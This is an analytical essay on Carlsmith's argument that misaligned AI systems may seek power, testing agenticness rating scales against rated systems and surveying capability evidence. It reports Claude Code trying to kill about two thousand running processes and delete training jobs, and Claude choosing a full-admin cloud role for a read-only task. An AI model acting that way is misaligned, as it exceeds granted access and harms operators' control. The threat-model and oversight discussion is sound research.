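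### Misaligned behaviour and power-seeking

The three properties concern what a system can do and work out, not whether its objectives are good, so Carlsmith also defines alignment. A system is fully aligned if it would not behave in a misaligned way on any physically possible input, and practically aligned if it does not do so on the inputs it will actually receive. An input is information that arrives through the channels the system's designers intended, so a system can be fully aligned even if tampering with its network would make it misbehave. Carlsmith compares this to a soldier's loyalty, which need not withstand brain surgery. Full alignment doesn't require shared values either, so a cleaning robot can be fully aligned without knowing its owner's politics.

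He then defines the same two standards for power-seeking alone. A system is fully PS-aligned if no physically possible input would lead it to seek power in a misaligned way, and practically PS-aligned if no input it actually receives leads it to do so.

Carlsmith's Instrumental Convergence hypothesis is about APS systems that are already less than fully aligned. It states that if some of such a system's misaligned behaviour involves strategically aware planning for problematic objectives, then "in general and by default" we should expect the system to be less than fully PS-aligned as well. Let $X$ be the set of physically possible inputs. Write $M(x)$ if input $x$ leads the system to misaligned behaviour that involves this kind of planning, and $P(x)$ if it leads to misaligned power-seeking. The hypothesis is then

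$$\text{if } M(x) \text{ for some } x \in X, \text{ then, by default, } P(y) \text{ for some } y \in X.$$

The inputs $x$ and $y$ can be different, and the system may never receive either of them. An APS system could therefore fit the hypothesis and never seek power, because the circumstances in which it would never arise. The hypothesis also does not apply to a fully aligned system, or to one that does harm only through incompetence. It is much narrower than the familiar claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to want power.

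The hypothesis rests on the usefulness of power. Strategic awareness lets a system recognise that power is useful, and planning lets it act on this. Power would also be useful to systems with good objectives, but Carlsmith notes that their objectives can include limits on how they may get it. Critics doubt that much follows from the usefulness of power. Thorstad (2026), for example, argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent may decline to pursue what would serve its goals.

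### The electrical grid

Carlsmith uses an imaginary AI that runs an electrical grid to show that a system can be misaligned without seeking power. Its designers intend it to supply two towns, A and B, but a fault in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. People in town B may be seriously harmed as a result. But the system has not tried to gain power, for example by hacking into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A. It also has not tried to keep the power it has by resisting the engineers who come to take it off the grid. Carlsmith considers it much less dangerous for that reason.

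So far the grid controller could be quite a simple program. Carlsmith then imagines an APS version, which plans strategically to send electricity only to town A and models the world well enough to represent how gaining more power would help it. Even this system might not seek power, because it might never consider plans that involve doing so or its criteria might rank those plans very low. Since such a system is conceivable, Carlsmith calls the hypothesis empirical rather than conceptual. How often real systems resemble this one depends on how people train them.

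Training might well produce such systems. Developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they can see, and this could teach a system not to consider power-seeking plans even if its objectives remain flawed in other ways. Carlsmith says that this would be great news, but he has doubts. The system would have to keep overlooking something useful that it is well able to notice, which he calls "a delicate dance". A possible precedent is that people seldom consider murder when they make plans, perhaps because they were raised not to. But murder would seldom help them anyway, and Carlsmith expects people to consider it more often when it would help.

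Carlsmith also lists this part of the argument among the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead. He wants to say that we should expect a system to seek power by default if it plans in pursuit of a problematic objective in some circumstance, power would promote that objective there, and its models put it in a position to recognise this. He tried to define planning and strategic awareness so that this inference would work, but he warns that it may fail under looser definitions, and that people may slip between the strict and loose definitions as they argue. Someone would be making this mistake if they saw the bank's coding agent write a to-do list before editing files and concluded that it was an agentic planner in Carlsmith's sense.

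### Agency and motivation

Carlsmith's *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) divides the requirements into agency, motivation and incentive prerequisites. The four agency prerequisites split the earlier idea of a strategically aware planner into separate conditions, so a system can meet some without meeting the others.

Planning ability means that the system can search over plans, choose among them by some criteria and carry them out. Planning-driven behaviour means that planning actually produces the behaviour in question. People who can plan a holiday in detail still buy the same sandwich every day out of habit, and a language model may likewise be able to plan but not do so when it writes a given reply. Coherent execution means that the system sticks to its plan long enough to complete it. Carlsmith gives the human example of a person who resolves to go to the gym every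 day and doesn't. An agent would fail in the same way if it began hiding a copy of its password but switched to an incompatible project before finishing.

The remaining agency prerequisite is that the system considers at least one plan for seeking power. This goes beyond strategic awareness, since the APS grid controller could work out what power would do for it and still never consider getting any. Carlsmith describes two ways a plan can go unconsidered. It may be so unattractive that the system would have rejected it anyway, as when an employee has never thought of embezzling from the company but would dismiss the idea at once. Or the system may have missed a plan it would have chosen, as when a sociopath who feels no guilt hasn't thought of robbing his elderly neighbour. Carlsmith finds it more worrying to rely on the second kind of omission, because people's safety would then depend on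 a superintelligent system continuing to make mistakes by its own standards.

The first of two motivation prerequisites is concern for outcomes, which Carlsmith calls consequentialism. Some part of the system's motivation must be about what happens in the world, though other parts can be about following rules. Power is useful for bringing things about, so it offers little to a system that cares only about never telling a lie. The outcome doesn't have to be the system's ultimate aim. Carlsmith imagines an AI that wants only to act in ways a hypothetical judge would approve of. The judge doesn't exist, so its approval is not an event in the world. But if the judge would approve of causing some real outcome, the AI has a reason to cause it, and power might help.

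The other motivation prerequisite is an adequate time horizon. The system must care about outcomes far enough ahead that it could both gain the power and put it to use. If gaining it would take a time $t_g$ and using it a time $t_u$, the horizon $H$ must satisfy

$$H \geq t_g + t_u.$$

In Carlsmith's example, an agent has a coding task due in ten minutes. Extra computing power might help in principle, but the agent may not have time to hack into another company's servers to get it. How much time is enough depends on the system, because a faster or better-placed one needs less. Carlsmith had already noted in 2021 that an extremely capable system could do a lot of harm even in a short time. He also thought that systems with short-term objectives would be more likely to give up power once they had finished with it.

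Developers could accidentally give a model a motive with no time limit. In Carlsmith's example, a company trains a model to be harmless, meaning that it should refuse dangerous requests, but the model also comes to want to minimise harm in the distant future.

A system that met all these conditions might still have no good reason to seek power. The incentive prerequisites require that seeking power is the better choice by the system's own standards, given its options and everything it cares about. Carlsmith now thinks his 2021 report left this too vague.

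He judged in February 2025 that existing AI agents already had planning ability, planning-driven behaviour, coherent execution and concern for outcomes, "at least in weak forms". He found it harder to say whether they considered power-seeking options or had long enough time horizons. The qualification matters because he had earlier warned that the prediction of power-seeking may not hold for loose versions of planning.

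### Ngo's six abilities

Carlsmith thought Richard Ngo's 2020 analysis was probably the most similar to his own among earlier analyses of AI risk. Ngo lists six abilities that together make a system goal-directed. Each is a matter of degree, and Ngo offers the list as a starting point rather than a complete definition.

| Ability in Ngo's account | A system that lacks it | Closest condition in Carlsmith's work |
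|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness: understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | A sophisticated physics model that leaves itself out of its picture of the world | Strategic awareness |
| Planning: considering a wide range of courses of action, including long ones | A question-answerer that considers only plans of one fixed form | Planning ability |
| Consequentialism: judging plans by their outcomes | An agent that follows rules whatever happens | Concern for outcomes |
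| Scale: taking account of effects that are far away or far in the future | An agent that cares only about small, nearby events | Adequate time horizon |
| Coherence: being united behind the plan it judges best | A group of AIs whose members want different things | Coherent execution |
| Flexibility: adapting plans as circumstances change | An agent that can carry out a plan but can't rethink it | None |

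The agenticness properties match Carlsmith's prerequisites only loosely. A system could have some self-awareness, in that it knows its outputs affect the world, but have no idea what it could do with more computing power. Scale covers distance as well as time. Flexibility has no counterpart among the prerequisites, although a plan to gain power would probably need it because the people whose power is at stake would react.

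Ngo does not include intelligence on the list and thinks goal-directedness would not simply emerge from it. Training has to develop the abilities on the list, and a model could learn to answer questions that no human can answer and still acquire none of them. The human visual system does difficult and very useful work but isn't very goal-directed in its own right.

Ngo also distinguishes what designers built a system to do from what the system itself aims to do. An AI might accumulate great wealth by trading shares well without having any goal of becoming powerful, or people might give power to an AI. Conversely, a highly goal-directed AI might never seek influence if its goal was to remain subordinate to humans.

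### Which conditions are necessary

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of the 2025 essay, described the agency and motivation conditions as "necessary structural features". The 2025 essay calls them conditions for the "paradigmatic" kind of power-seeking, which is more accurate because Carlsmith allows for exceptions. If power kept helping a system during training, the system might come to value power for its own sake, without wanting it as a means to some further outcome. He regards this as a real possibility but notes that the argument for it would be different, because it would depend on how training shapes a system's motives rather than on the usefulness of power for many different goals. He also mentions an "exotic" case in which an AI with a very short time horizon helps another AI gain power because it suspects that it is in a simulation and will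 soon get a reward for helping.

Power-seeking arguments may not even require planning. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an artificial general intelligence that couldn't plan might still seek power dangerously by following rules of thumb. It also argues that any system deserving the name would probably be able to plan, since a neural network can learn to plan internally even if its designers didn't build in a planning procedure.

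An experiment at OpenAI gives some support to the idea of power-seeking by rule of thumb. Researchers trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. They rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders nevertheless learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks, and then to lock away a ramp before the seekers could use it to get in. Carlsmith cites this as a rudimentary case of AIs discovering that resources are useful, but adds that it isn't clear how much planning was involved. Reward during training may have been enough to make grabbing the ramp a habit.

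Carlsmith also sketches a version of his argument that doesn't mention planning. If a system reliably brings about a certain kind of outcome in many complex circumstances, and we expect it to do so in a new one where power would help, then we should expect it to seek power there. It is hard to justify expecting its behaviour to carry over, especially if its developers trained it to get results without visible power-seeking. He thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on planning.

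In the checklist below, a condition is "necessary" if Carlsmith's main argument, in which a misaligned system seeks power as a means to something else, does not apply without it. A system that doesn't meet the condition might still gain power in another way. A condition is "central case" if he uses it to describe the typical route to power-seeking but allows exceptions or expects it to hold only by default.

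1. Advanced capability (necessary): the system outperforms the best humans on some tasks that give significant power.
2. Planning ability (necessary): it can search over plans, choose among them by some criteria and carry them out.
3. Planning-driven behaviour (necessary): planning produces the behaviour in question, and the system isn't merely generating text that describes a plan.
4. Strategic awareness (necessary): the models it plans with show, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining or keeping power would bring about.
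5. Problematic objectives (necessary): in some possible circumstances, it plans for objectives that lead it to behave in ways its designers did not intend.
6. Coherent execution (central case): it sticks to a plan for long enough to complete it.
7. Consideration of power-seeking options (central case): at least one of the plans it considers involves gaining or keeping power in unintended ways.
8. Concern for outcomes (central case): it cares, at least in part, about what happens in the world.
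9. Adequate time horizon (central case): it cares about outcomes far enough ahead to gain power and then use it.
10. Favourable incentives (central case): given its options and everything it cares about, seeking power is the better choice by its own standards.

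## Four rated systems checked for the required properties

In April 2025 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel used their scales to rate four systems: AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and a Waymo driverless taxi. Carlsmith has discussed AlphaGo, self-driving cars in general, and GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT-3.5. This makes it possible to check whether the highly rated systems are also the ones with the properties his argument requires. All four rated systems are old by the standards of late 2026. AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, newer models have replaced both language models, and Waymo's software has changed since Carlsmith wrote.

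### The published profiles

AlphaGo gets a 3 for autonomy because it evaluates positions and chooses moves without human oversight, though people start and end the games and deal with technical faults. Its efficacy is 1 because it can affect only the outcome of a simulated game whose rules it can't change. It gets a 2 for goal complexity because it has a single goal, maximising its probability of winning, but needs a complex series of moves to reach it. It plays only Go, so its generality is 1.

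ChatGPT-3.5, rated as a chat service without tools, gets a 2 for autonomy because it composes its own answers but needs a person to start each task and check the result. It also gets a 2 for efficacy, because it can influence what people think and decide but can't act online by itself. It gets a 3 for generality because it can look up information, give advice and translate. Its 3 for goal complexity is harder to understand. That level requires breaking a complex goal into subgoals, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that ChatGPT-3.5 lacks the active reasoning to do this when a request is complex enough. They seem to have given it a 3 because it responds sensibly to many complicated requests.

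Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets a 3 for autonomy because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. It gets a 3 for efficacy because it works mostly through people but can also operate a browser and other software. It gets a 4 for goal complexity because it coordinates several objectives, and a 3 for generality.

The Waymo car gets a 4 on every scale except generality, where it gets a 2 because it only drives. It navigates traffic on its own, although Waymo monitors it remotely and it may request help in unusual situations. Its actions on the road are physical and often irreversible. It also has to balance safety, speed and comfort while planning a route, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law.

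### The same systems against Carlsmith's list

Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as an agentic planner without strategic awareness. AlphaGo generally plays better with more computing power, which lets it search further ahead. A player that wanted to win and understood this would have a reason to acquire more computers. AlphaGo can't plan to do this, because the only actions it can represent are moves in the game. It also lacks advanced capability, even though it outplays every human, because skill at Go, like skill at chess, brings little power.

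Carlsmith's verdict on self-driving cars is the same but more tentative. Advanced capability is a separate question, and there is some evidence that these cars drive better than people. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars have more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. But Carlsmith's standard is the best humans, not human drivers in general, and driving well is not the sort of skill he has in mind. A million perfect self-driving cars might make a company powerful, but the cars themselves would not hold that power.

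Carlsmith left open whether a system like GPT-3 plans. ChatGPT-3.5 could write a decent paragraph on why an AI might resist being switched off, but that doesn't show it would use such knowledge to plan. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that the AI systems of the time were "some combination of non-agentic-planning and strategically unaware". He later judged that AI agents could plan at least weakly, which presumably applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. Neither ChatGPT-3.5 nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet could outperform leading scientists, hackers or strategists at their own work.

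In the table below, the verdicts in italics are Carlsmith's own, about the system itself or its general type. The others are the author's.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No | *Yes* | *No* |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | No | *Open* | Open |
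| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | No | Weakly | Open |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | No | *Yes, tentatively* | *No, tentatively* |

### What the counterexamples prove

The Waymo car has the highest rating for autonomy and efficacy and the joint highest for goal complexity. If Carlsmith is right that it lacks strategic awareness, a 4 on any of those scales does not imply strategic awareness.

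AlphaGo shows that a system with low ratings can still plan. It is the clearest planner of the four, yet it has the lowest rating on every scale except autonomy. It rates below ChatGPT-3.5 even on goal complexity, the scale that sounds closest to planning. That scale measures how complicated a goal a system can handle, whereas planning concerns how the system chooses its actions. AlphaGo has a very simple goal, but it examines a great many possible continuations before each move.

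The factory robots that Chan and colleagues describe as autonomous but lacking agency suggest that a system could be autonomous without planning. A robot can repeat the same weld all night without an operator and without comparing the likely results of different actions. AlphaGo and Waymo can't serve as examples because Carlsmith counts both as planners. The robot's level on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is debatable. It might be 1, because the robot performs a single automated task, or 4, because it performs all of its tasks unaided in the right circumstances. Only a rating of 4 would make it an example of autonomy without planning on their scale.

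Even full autonomy, level 5, does not imply planning. A floodgate controller that follows fixed rules and never needs supervision would be fully autonomous without planning anything. The example has to be imaginary for now, because Waymo gets only a 4 for autonomy and, as Lassiter and Bent note, fully autonomous agents appear in the taxonomies but are not in operation. An imaginary counterexample is enough, since an implication has to hold in every possible case.

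Unlike the lower levels of generality, the top level, level 5, would imply the knowledge needed for strategic awareness. A system at that level can do every human cognitive task, including predicting what would happen if it had more computing power. However, it might not use that knowledge when it plans.

Waymo shows that an AI system can be rated highly without having strategic awareness, but a high rating could still be good evidence of it. The number 2 refutes the claim that all prime numbers are odd, yet a number picked from between 1 and 1,000 and known only to be prime is almost certainly odd, because 167 of the 168 primes in that range are. Strategic awareness could be similarly common among highly rated AI systems, with Waymo as a rare exception.

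Four systems can't settle how common the required properties are, especially since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose them to illustrate different kinds of agent. In the table, it is unclear whether the two systems rated 3 for generality have strategic awareness, while the two rated lower lack it. This could easily be more than a coincidence, because the text needed to train a model to work in many fields will include a good deal about money, computers and people switching machines off.

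### One model in two products

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a more current example. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes an agent that edits files, runs commands, uses a browser through the user's logged-in accounts, schedules future work for itself and can run unattended in the cloud. The ratings that follow are the author's own and apply to Claude Code as it stood in November 2026.

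Its autonomy depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Manual mode the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent goes back to asking the user if the second model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode fits level 4, which combines independence in certain circumstances with human oversight outside them. Manual mode is closer to level 2 because the user has to stay engaged throughout.

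The agent can make substantial and lasting changes, which counts as intermediate impact. In one session at Anthropic, it tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of running software and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The second model stopped it. As with the bank's coding agent, the type of environment is debatable, but people often can't reset live computer systems, so the physical column seems the best match. That gives an efficacy of 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. In Manual mode, most of the agent's effects go through a person, so the environment is mediated and the efficacy falls to 3.

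The agent gets a 4 for goal complexity. Soldani reports that it can delegate to as many as a thousand copies of itself in one run, which involves dividing and sequencing a lot of work, but the user normally sets the overall goal. It also gets a 4 for generality, because the models behind it can work in most intellectual fields, although a strict assessor might give it a 3.

Suppose a company offers the same model as a plain chat service without tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's reasons for giving ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for both autonomy and efficacy would also apply to this service. Its other two ratings should stay about the same, because the model can still break down a hard problem within an answer. An assessor who thinks that pursuing a goal requires action might lower the goal complexity rating to 3.

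| Deployment of the same model | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Code in Manual mode | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Plain chat without tools | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

A user in a terminal can switch from auto mode to Manual mode by pressing Shift+Tab. This lowers two of the ratings, but it presumably doesn't change how the model plans or what information it has about money, computing power and shutdown.

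Staufer and colleagues also found that Claude Code's autonomy varies with its settings, and rated it from L1 to L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Their ratings describe the product at the end of 2025. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, so many users' agents became more autonomous without a change of model. Lassiter and Bent observe that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. The model's scores on those benchmarks would not have reflected this change.

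The lower rating in Manual mode may also overstate the user's control. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and someone who approves nearly everything is not providing much oversight. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request during a coding session. The testers refused 13.6% of these requests, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, however, and may have been less careful than usual.

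Moving from the coding agent to plain chat is a bigger change than switching modes and could affect the required properties. Carlsmith allows that a system that only answers questions can plan, so removing the tools doesn't in itself remove planning. But some of the coding agent's planning may depend on the software around the model, which lets it act, read the result and revise its plan. Advanced capability may also depend on the product. To meet Carlsmith's requirement, a system must be able to almost fully automate a task like hacking, and a chatbot that can't run programs can't do that, even if it explains the method well.

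It is also hard to tell whether Claude Code is strategically aware. Someone at Anthropic once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. That role is certainly power in Carlsmith's sense. A power-seeking system might have done this, but so might a careless one that chose the first role it found that included billing. Telling the two apart would require knowing why Claude chose the role, and the four ratings don't help with that.

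### Are driving systems a fair test?

A critic might object that Waymo cars are a poor guide to language-model agents, which most people now mean by "AI agents". A car's software contains information about roads, while a language model is trained on text about history, management and computer security, and probably on many arguments about whether AIs would resist shutdown. Perhaps every highly rated language-model agent is strategically aware, and the Waymo example is an exception of little importance.

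The critic is right that Waymo is a counterexample only to a claim about AI systems in general. That claim still matters for governance, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate cars and chatbots on the same scales, and a rule for every system with level 4 autonomy would cover both. A language-model agent's knowledge of power comes mainly from the model's training, and the plain chat service has the same knowledge but much lower ratings for autonomy and efficacy. So even if all the highly rated agents were strategically aware, many of the low-rated ones might be too, and those two ratings would do little to identify which systems were strategically aware.

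Driving systems have also become more like language models. The driving software that Waymo described in 2025 includes a model trained using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI, to draw on Gemini's knowledge of the world. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, and the model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route even if the lanes are physically clear. Carlsmith assumed that self-driving cars planned with little more than maps and short-term traffic predictions, so his verdict is less secure than it was in 2021.

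It is probably still correct, because knowing that a burning vehicle is dangerous is very different from knowing what one could do with more computing power. Waymo fine-tunes the Gemini-based model on driving tasks, then trains smaller models to imitate the full system, which is too big to run in a car. It is unclear how much of Gemini's broader knowledge remains after this process. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that a separate safety system checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law. This check restricts the car's actions but is not evidence about what its planner understands.

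Some Waymo cars now also have a Gemini assistant for passengers. *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that passengers can use it to change the music, learn about a building they are passing or ask for the car to pull over. It can't control the car's movement or route, and it has no access to live driving data. Like the imaginary office assistant, the car has a language model that does none of its planning. An assessor who questioned the car to test for strategic awareness would be testing a model that takes no part in the driving.

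## Complex goals, complex environments and advanced capability

Goal complexity, environmental complexity and adaptability, like advanced capability, all concern what a system can do. But a system can score highly on one of these scales without having advanced capability. The Waymo car gets a 4 for goal complexity, yet it only drives. It is harder to tell whether a system could score highly on all three scales and still lack advanced capability.

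An AI office manager as good as a decent human one could run a large office for a year, dealing with suppliers, builders and the tax authority. Its goals would be varied and fairly difficult, its work would involve many parties over a long period, and it would handle surprises such as a burst boiler well. Shavit and colleagues would presumably rate it highly on all three scales, since their example of high adaptability is an ordinary human customer-service representative. But it would do nothing better than the best humans, so it would lack advanced capability.

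### What the scales leave out

None of the three scales has a point at which a system becomes more capable than people. Shavit and colleagues let an assessor count target levels of reliability, speed and safety as part of a goal, so the assessor could include "better than any human" as a target but doesn't have to. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, an agent that plans a wedding adequately and one that plans it better than any human could both get a 4.

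Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also describe a scale by Morris and colleagues that rates performance separately from breadth. "Competent" systems perform at the level of the median skilled adult, "expert" systems at the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" systems at the 99th, while "superhuman" systems outperform all humans. Only the superhuman level clearly meets Carlsmith's standard.

The scales also count every kind of task. A robot that restored damaged frescoes better than any living conservator would be pursuing a very complex goal, but its skill wouldn't let it take control of anything from people. Carlsmith restricts his list to tasks that bring power because he wants to identify systems whose combined power-seeking could plausibly disempower nearly everyone.

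Finally, a system with advanced capability must almost fully automate the task. Suppose an AI finds promising drug molecules faster than any chemist, but people still make the drugs, run the trials and persuade the regulator. The AI achieves a difficult goal but has not automated drug development. This requirement matters because people who still do a necessary part of the work can stop doing it.

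Level 5, the top of the generality scale, might bring advanced capability in practice, even though its definition doesn't guarantee it. An agent at that level can do every human cognitive task, including hacking and military strategy. Matching the best human hackers isn't enough for advanced capability, but Carlsmith lets many systems count together, and thousands of copies that each matched those hackers and never slept would probably outperform any human team.

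### Difficulty and range

Shavit and colleagues call agenticness distinct from performance and generality, but their goal complexity scale combines the difficulty and range of goals. Their own example of higher goal complexity is a system that answers questions across programming and law, so distinguishing between achieving many goals and answering questions on many subjects would not remove this tension.

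The combination makes it harder to infer advanced capability from the score. Let $q_i$ be a system's performance on task $i$, $c_i$ the performance of a competent person, and $b_i$ that of the best person. Let $P$ be the set of tasks that bring significant power. The system's range is roughly the number of tasks it does competently:

$$R = \#\{\,i : q_i \geq c_i\,\}.$$

Advanced capability instead requires, in addition to near-full automation,

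$$q_i > b_i \quad \text{for some } i \in P.$$

The office manager has a large $R$ but never exceeds $b_i$. A program that could only break into computers, but did it better than anyone, would have a tiny $R$ and would satisfy the inequality. Shavit and colleagues don't say how to weigh the difficulty of that program's goal against its narrow range, so two assessors could disagree about its goal complexity even if they agreed on everything it can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this problem by rating generality separately.

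Goal complexity will still tend to rise with capability, partly because Shavit and colleagues define it to include performance and breadth. An assessor who found that the two rise together would therefore have learned less about the world than it might seem.

### Measuring goals by task length

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's rough measure of goal complexity compares an agent's tasks with what people need. For this measure, they cite a method from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes human experts. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes, because the five hours is the time a human expert would need.

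METR's original method assumes that a model's chance of success depends on the logarithm of the human time. If $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ the model's horizon, and $\beta$ a number for how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The horizon can be much shorter if the model has to be reliable. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%. These figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8, which would put the horizon for 99% success at around half a minute. This is a rough extrapolation from two numbers, but it suggests that a model that can do a job half the time may still be far from almost fully automating it.

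Horizons have since grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours. The 12-hour estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

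*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

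Two reanalyses suggest treating individual horizons with caution. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated them for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

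Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not establish advanced capability. METR bases a task's length on the average time of the people who completed it, not on the time of the best person in the field. A long horizon therefore shows that a model can often complete tasks that take a competent expert a long time. METR also measures the horizon mainly on software tasks, so it is weak evidence about persuasion or political strategy.

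### Persuasion

Persuasion is on Carlsmith's list, and researchers have compared AI directly with some of the best human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how many points each group of humans moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how many more points the AI moved it.

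| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, and prizes of up to £1,000 gave them good reason to try hard. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 crowd workers, tournament performers and debaters had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

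In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

The AI also automated this task, since it conducted each conversation by itself. It is less clear how much power the task brings. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers, whereas a political campaign would have to find people willing to talk to an AI for 15 minutes. But small shifts can decide a close election, and a misaligned system might need to persuade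 only the few people who audit it.

### Hacking and research

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK that two years of expert review had missed. HAWK is a proposed standard for digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. In about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, the model found a previously unexploited symmetry in the mathematics behind HAWK. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected work of recovering a key from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

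The researcher who worked with the model was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The discovery was therefore close to fully automated, but checking such discoveries may still require substantial human work. The model also improved the best attack of its type on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, making it 200 to 800 times faster. Developing the attack took a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it worked.

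Other findings suggest that the HAWK result was not a fluke. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models tested on CryptanalysisBench broke 65% to 86% of the easier encryption schemes and six to 12 full-strength ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, and 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

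AI research itself is harder to assess because people and models do it together. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study which concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Progress could also double in speed while people still did indispensable work, so the doubling doesn't show that AI research is almost fully automated.

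Some frontier models probably have advanced capability in at least a narrow form, because they are more persuasive in text than the best humans tested and have found weaknesses in cryptography that leading experts overlooked. The main doubts are how much power these skills bring and how much of the surrounding work still needs people.

### Uneven performance

The same generation of models falls short at ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models averaged 65%. A follow-up the next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that topped Epoch's general capabilities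 index.

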